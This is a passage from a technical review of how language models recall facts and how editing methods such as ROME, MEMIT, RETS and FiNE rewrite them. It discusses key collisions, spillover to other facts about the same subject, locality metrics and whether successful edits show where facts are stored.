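Park and Jo found an early subject site in masked diffusion models, but it was weaker than in comparable GPT-style models, even for facts that the models recalled with similar confidence. These traces also used subject noise, so they have the same limitation. Park and Jo then disabled MLP layers without adding noise and again found that the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token mattered most. Relation noise would be more informative in these models than in GPT because their attention runs in both directions, so noise in later words can affect the subject's tokens.

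Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. The study added noise to the subject but restored outputs only at the final position, so it doesn't test the early site at the last subject token. The best layer they found was 44 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they chose layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral-8x7B. They state that their effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

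They did include a control of the kind the SMAP traces lacked. In Qwen3, restoring one expert's contribution from the clean run of the same fact raised the correct answer's score relative to a wrong answer by 0.463, while a contribution from a different fact changed it by −0.032. So the restored update at the final position carries something specific to the fact or its answer, not just a sign that the model has reached a general stage of recall.

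*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) comes closer to testing what the subject's state contains. It tests four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the year changes the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus, while the subject and relation stay the same.

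Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year and found two routes by which it affects the answer. In the early-to-middle layers, the subject's tokens take in information about the year. From the middle layers onward, the final position also attends to the year directly, and upper MLP layers turn that information into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes add up, and the model uses both for most prompts. Changing the relation also had a much larger effect than changing the year on which attention heads drew on the subject's state. This supports the idea that the relation helps select what the model extracts, in addition to any direct contribution it makes to the answer.

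They then copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with a different year. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second year's, while the scores of other answers from the same subject's history barely changed. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The state at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" therefore holds the player's identity and also favours a particular object, and it depends on what came before the name.

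All of their prompts put the year first and the relation last, so the subject's state could take in the year but not the relation. The same swap would work on relation words that come before the name, such as changing "mother tongue" to "birthplace" in a prompt about Isabelle Breitman. Little might change, since restoring outputs at the last subject token added only 0.04 points in Liu and colleagues' relation traces. But that average may include prompts with no relation words before the name, where the effect has to be zero.

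## What goes wrong when an edit is keyed to the subject

ROME writes each new fact under a key that depends only on the subject's name. A second edit to the same subject should therefore overwrite the first, and an edit to one fact should disturb other facts about that subject. Experiments have found both problems, but it is less clear what they imply about where the model stored the original facts.

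### Two facts under one key

Suppose the weight matrix W has two rows and two columns, all zeros, and C is the identity matrix. For a key of length one, ROME's update then just adds the correction, v − Wk, multiplied by the key. Let the key for Lionel Messi be k = (1, 0). An edit to Messi's native language writes the value (1, 0). With a semicolon between rows, the new matrix is

W₁ = [1 0; 0 0], so W₁k = (1, 0)

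A second edit, to Messi's club, needs the value (0, 1). The key is the same, so the correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and

W₂ = [0 0; 1 0], so W₂k = (0, 1)

The second edit has erased the first value, so W₂ is exactly the matrix that the second edit would have produced alone. If the second edit had been for another player with the key (0, 1), the matrix would have kept both values. When the two keys are only partly similar, the second edit partly changes the first value. For example, after a second edit with the key (0.6, 0.8), the matrix would return (0.64, 0.6) for Messi instead of (1, 0).

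The loss is avoidable in principle. If later layers read the language from the first number and the club from the second, the value (1, 1) would preserve both facts. But when making the second edit, ROME would find this value only by chance, because its objective covers only the new fact and the prompt "Lionel Messi is a", not the earlier edit.

Writing both facts at once doesn't solve the problem either. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands of facts together. It chooses the weights that fit all the new pairs as closely as possible. When two pairs have the same key but different values, the closest fit is roughly the average of the values, here (0.5, 0.5), which may express neither fact.

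### Editing one subject several times

CounterFact, the dataset researchers usually use to test these edits, could hardly reveal the problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject (21,919 records for 20,391 subjects). In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, comparing multiple edits to the same subject against edits to different subjects.

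ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a refinement of MEMIT) did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods showed little difference, but they were also less effective in general. This doesn't show that they avoid the problem, because if a method often fails to write the first fact, there is often nothing for the second edit to undo.

Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits were damaging earlier ones by running sequences in which the last edit concerned either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was the same. They also compared the keys for pairs of MEMIT edits in GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed. The calculation with two-dimensional vectors predicts this result.

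*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Keys for one subject had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 across statements, questions and instructions. Keys for different subjects were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. This supports ROME's claim that the key represents the subject.

Edited models lose some earlier edits because of the update rule, not only because edits share keys. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 consecutive edits from CounterFact, where subjects rarely repeat, while a single batch of 10,000 edits remained effective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived an update that handles one edit at a time but always reaches the same weights as the batch. Their method still takes its keys from the last subject token,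 though, so when keys collide and the batch solution is a compromise between edits, their method reaches the same compromise.

### One value for all of a subject's edits

An earlier repair, MEMIT-Merge, groups the edits by subject and optimises a single value, the equivalent of (1, 1), to produce all the new answers. This resolves the conflict when prompts have the same form as those used for the edit, but Liu, Si and colleagues found that the edited models often failed when prompted for the same facts with questions or instructions.

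The RoSE paper explains the failure by comparing two distances. The first is how much random noise can be added to the value while the model still answers correctly more than 90% of the time. It averaged 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for joint ones. The second is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the wording changes, which averaged 26.1. For joint edits, the second distance exceeds the first, so rewording can push the value out of the region where it works. Replacing the matrix C with the identity matrix reduced the second distance to 17.4. RoSE makes this replacement and also optimises the value over several kinds of wording.

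They call the failure deterministic, which is too strong. The averages 23.3 and 26.1 are close, so individual edits probably fall on both sides of the limit. A change of wording also doesn't move the value in a random direction, as noise does. They found that the gradients for different relations of one subject were nearly orthogonal, which they say makes the joint value fragile. But if two gradients are orthogonal, a small step towards one fact leaves the other roughly unchanged. One would also expect nearly orthogonal gradients if a value had room for several separate properties.

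### Spillover to other relations

A single edit can also damage facts it wasn't meant to change. In *Relation Also Knows*, the study that traced relation words, Liu and colleagues added a test for this to CounterFact. After an edit, they prompted the model with a different relation for the same subject and checked whether the model still gave the original answer a higher probability than the newly written object. They built the test from the unedited model's top predictions, so the unedited model scores 100.

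They compared ROME with their own method, RETS, which edits a later MLP layer at the last relation token. Its key can reflect both the subject and the relation. RETS also has a constraint that protects other subjects. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Method | Paraphrases of the edit | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
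| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 | ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 | RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Moving the edit protects other relations, but the edit then generalises less well to paraphrases and interferes with other subjects instead. Without the constraint, RETS scored only 35.1 on other subjects in GPT-2 XL and 23.7 in GPT-J, presumably because prompts with the same relation produce similar keys at that position.

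In one example, a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL treat Messi as a native speaker of Chinese. The model then completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "Shanghai Shenhua" instead of "FC Barcelona". The new answer is still a football club, so the relation still controlled what kind of answer the model gave. The edit seems to have changed the information about Messi from which the model selected that answer. This fits the account in which the subject's state gathers attributes and later attention selects one.

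*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, in which the model had to give the same answer as before the edit. On other relations of the edited subject, ROME passed 37.4% of the time in GPT-J, 49.1% in LLaMA-2 and 41.9% in LLaMA-3. After an edit that made the actor Jean Smart a cello teacher, LLaMA-2 gave the Czech Republic as Smart's birthplace. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports similar scores for ROME on 120 edits about well-known entities, with 27% in GPT-2 XL and 53% in LLaMA2-7B.

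The KnowEdit experiments on Llama2-7b-chat show a related pattern. On WikiData-counterfact, a set of false facts about popular entities, ROME scored 98.57 for edit success, which is how often the model gives the new answer, including on rephrased prompts. It scored 55.92 for portability, which covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and questions that require reasoning from the new fact. It scored 51.97 for locality, which is how often the model keeps its original answers to questions that the edit should not affect, mostly about other relations of the same subject.

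ROME's edits disturbed half of the facts they should have left alone, yet hardly improved the model's answers on facts that should have changed with them. In Pan and colleagues' breakdown of portability for LLaMA-2, ROME scored 25.8 on logical consequences of the edit, about the same as the unedited model's 26.1.

Pan and colleagues blame imprecise localisation. Their alternative, FiNE, changes a few neurons that contribute most to the old answer, and it scored 84.2, 92.6 and 90.5 on other relations in the same three models. But their control experiment weakens this explanation, because editing randomly chosen neurons still scored 85.0, 89.4 and 84.1. Choosing the right neurons improved edit success in GPT-J and helped the edits carry over to other names for the subject, but it did little to protect other relations. That protection may come more from the small size of the edit.

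### Doubts about the locality scores

Some of these tests may miss damage. *Relation Also Knows* compares only two answers, such as "FC Barcelona" and "Chinese". A model that answers "Shanghai Shenhua" could pass, as long as it still ranks "FC Barcelona" above "Chinese".

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on prompts about other subjects. The usual two-answer score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the edited model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's on just 76.8% of the prompts.

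They then varied the strength of the term that protects other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The usual scores moved by at most about five points, while agreement on the most likely token ranged from 95.4% to 74.1% on CounterFact and from 82.6% to 29.4% on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. They also found that only about a third of the ZsRE locality questions had reference answers consistent with the unedited model's responses. For the rest, the score can't show whether the edit preserved the model's original answer.

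Comparing an edited model with the same model before the edit, as KnowEdit does, avoids this problem. The comparison can be too strict if it counts harmless rewording as damage, so a locality score near 50 doesn't necessarily mean the edit corrupted half of the facts. But rewording can't explain an output that places Messi in Shanghai.

### Whether a successful edit reveals the original location

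Meng and colleagues found a match between tracing and editing in averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match also holds for individual facts, as it should if a trace shows where the model stores a particular fact.

In "Does Localization Inform Editing?", Hase et al. (2023) edited GPT-J at several layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. They compared this score with the tracing effect, the fraction of the original answer's lost probability that came back when they restored MLP outputs around the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model.

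ROME succeeded so consistently that there was little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. This could have hidden a real relationship, so Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, fine-tuning and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. One task closely copied causal tracing by training the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, leaving 41.5% that tracing could have explained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

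The two results are compatible if the middle layers are good places to edit for reasons that apply to facts in general. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, but not with their use of successful edits as evidence of where a fact was originally stored.

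### What edits do inside the model

If an edit overrides the old fact instead of replacing it, the old fact should be recoverable. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, training one mask on 3,000 edits and testing it on 1,700 others. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the weights made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of the unseen cases. The figures were 79% for LLaMA-3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5. Masks for MEMIT edits reversed 70% to 78% of unseen edits.

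Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact by drawing excessive attention to a strong signal from the edited layer. In GPT-2 XL, that layer contributed 35 times more to the answer's score for edited facts than for original ones, and contributions from later attention layers rose sharply. Contributions from later MLP layers followed similar paths for both. When they applied the mask while making new edits, the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

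The evidence that information about the old fact survives is fairly good, although the test edits covered the same ten relations as the training edits. The evidence about attention is less direct. It comes from measuring how much attention layers added to the answer's score, which could rise because the layers copy a stronger signal, even if they attend to the subject no more than before. The survival of the old fact is also compatible with ROME's account of storage, in which several MLP layers contribute to recall and the edit changes only one.

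Cao and colleagues compared how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing weights, so it can't be specific to edits keyed to the subject. It may reflect how these models usually move an answer to the end of the prompt.

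An edited fact can emerge at different layers from a learned one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, gives the example of "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token by layer 24. This is only one case, but it suggests that the edit doesn't simply replace one stored object with another.

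### In defence of the subject key

Edits keyed to the subject do work on the facts they target. On ZsRE, Meng and colleagues found that ROME made the new answer the model's top prediction in 99.8% of cases. Its high scores on paraphrases also suggest that the key doesn't mainly capture the wording of one prompt.

Spillover doesn't refute ROME's storage hypothesis either. If a subject's value contains many properties, replacing it with a vector optimised for one of them should damage the rest. One could try to preserve the others by adding prompts about clubs or birthplaces to the objective while keeping the same key, much as MEMIT-Merge does for several new facts.

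The KnowEdit results suggest that the choice of layer isn't the main problem. FT-M, which fine-tunes one MLP layer chosen from ROME's tracing results, scored 76.76 for locality and 74.36 for portability on WikiData-counterfact, both well above ROME's scores, with an edit success of 100. Changing the weights in a better way can therefore reduce the spillover without moving the edit to a different part of the network.
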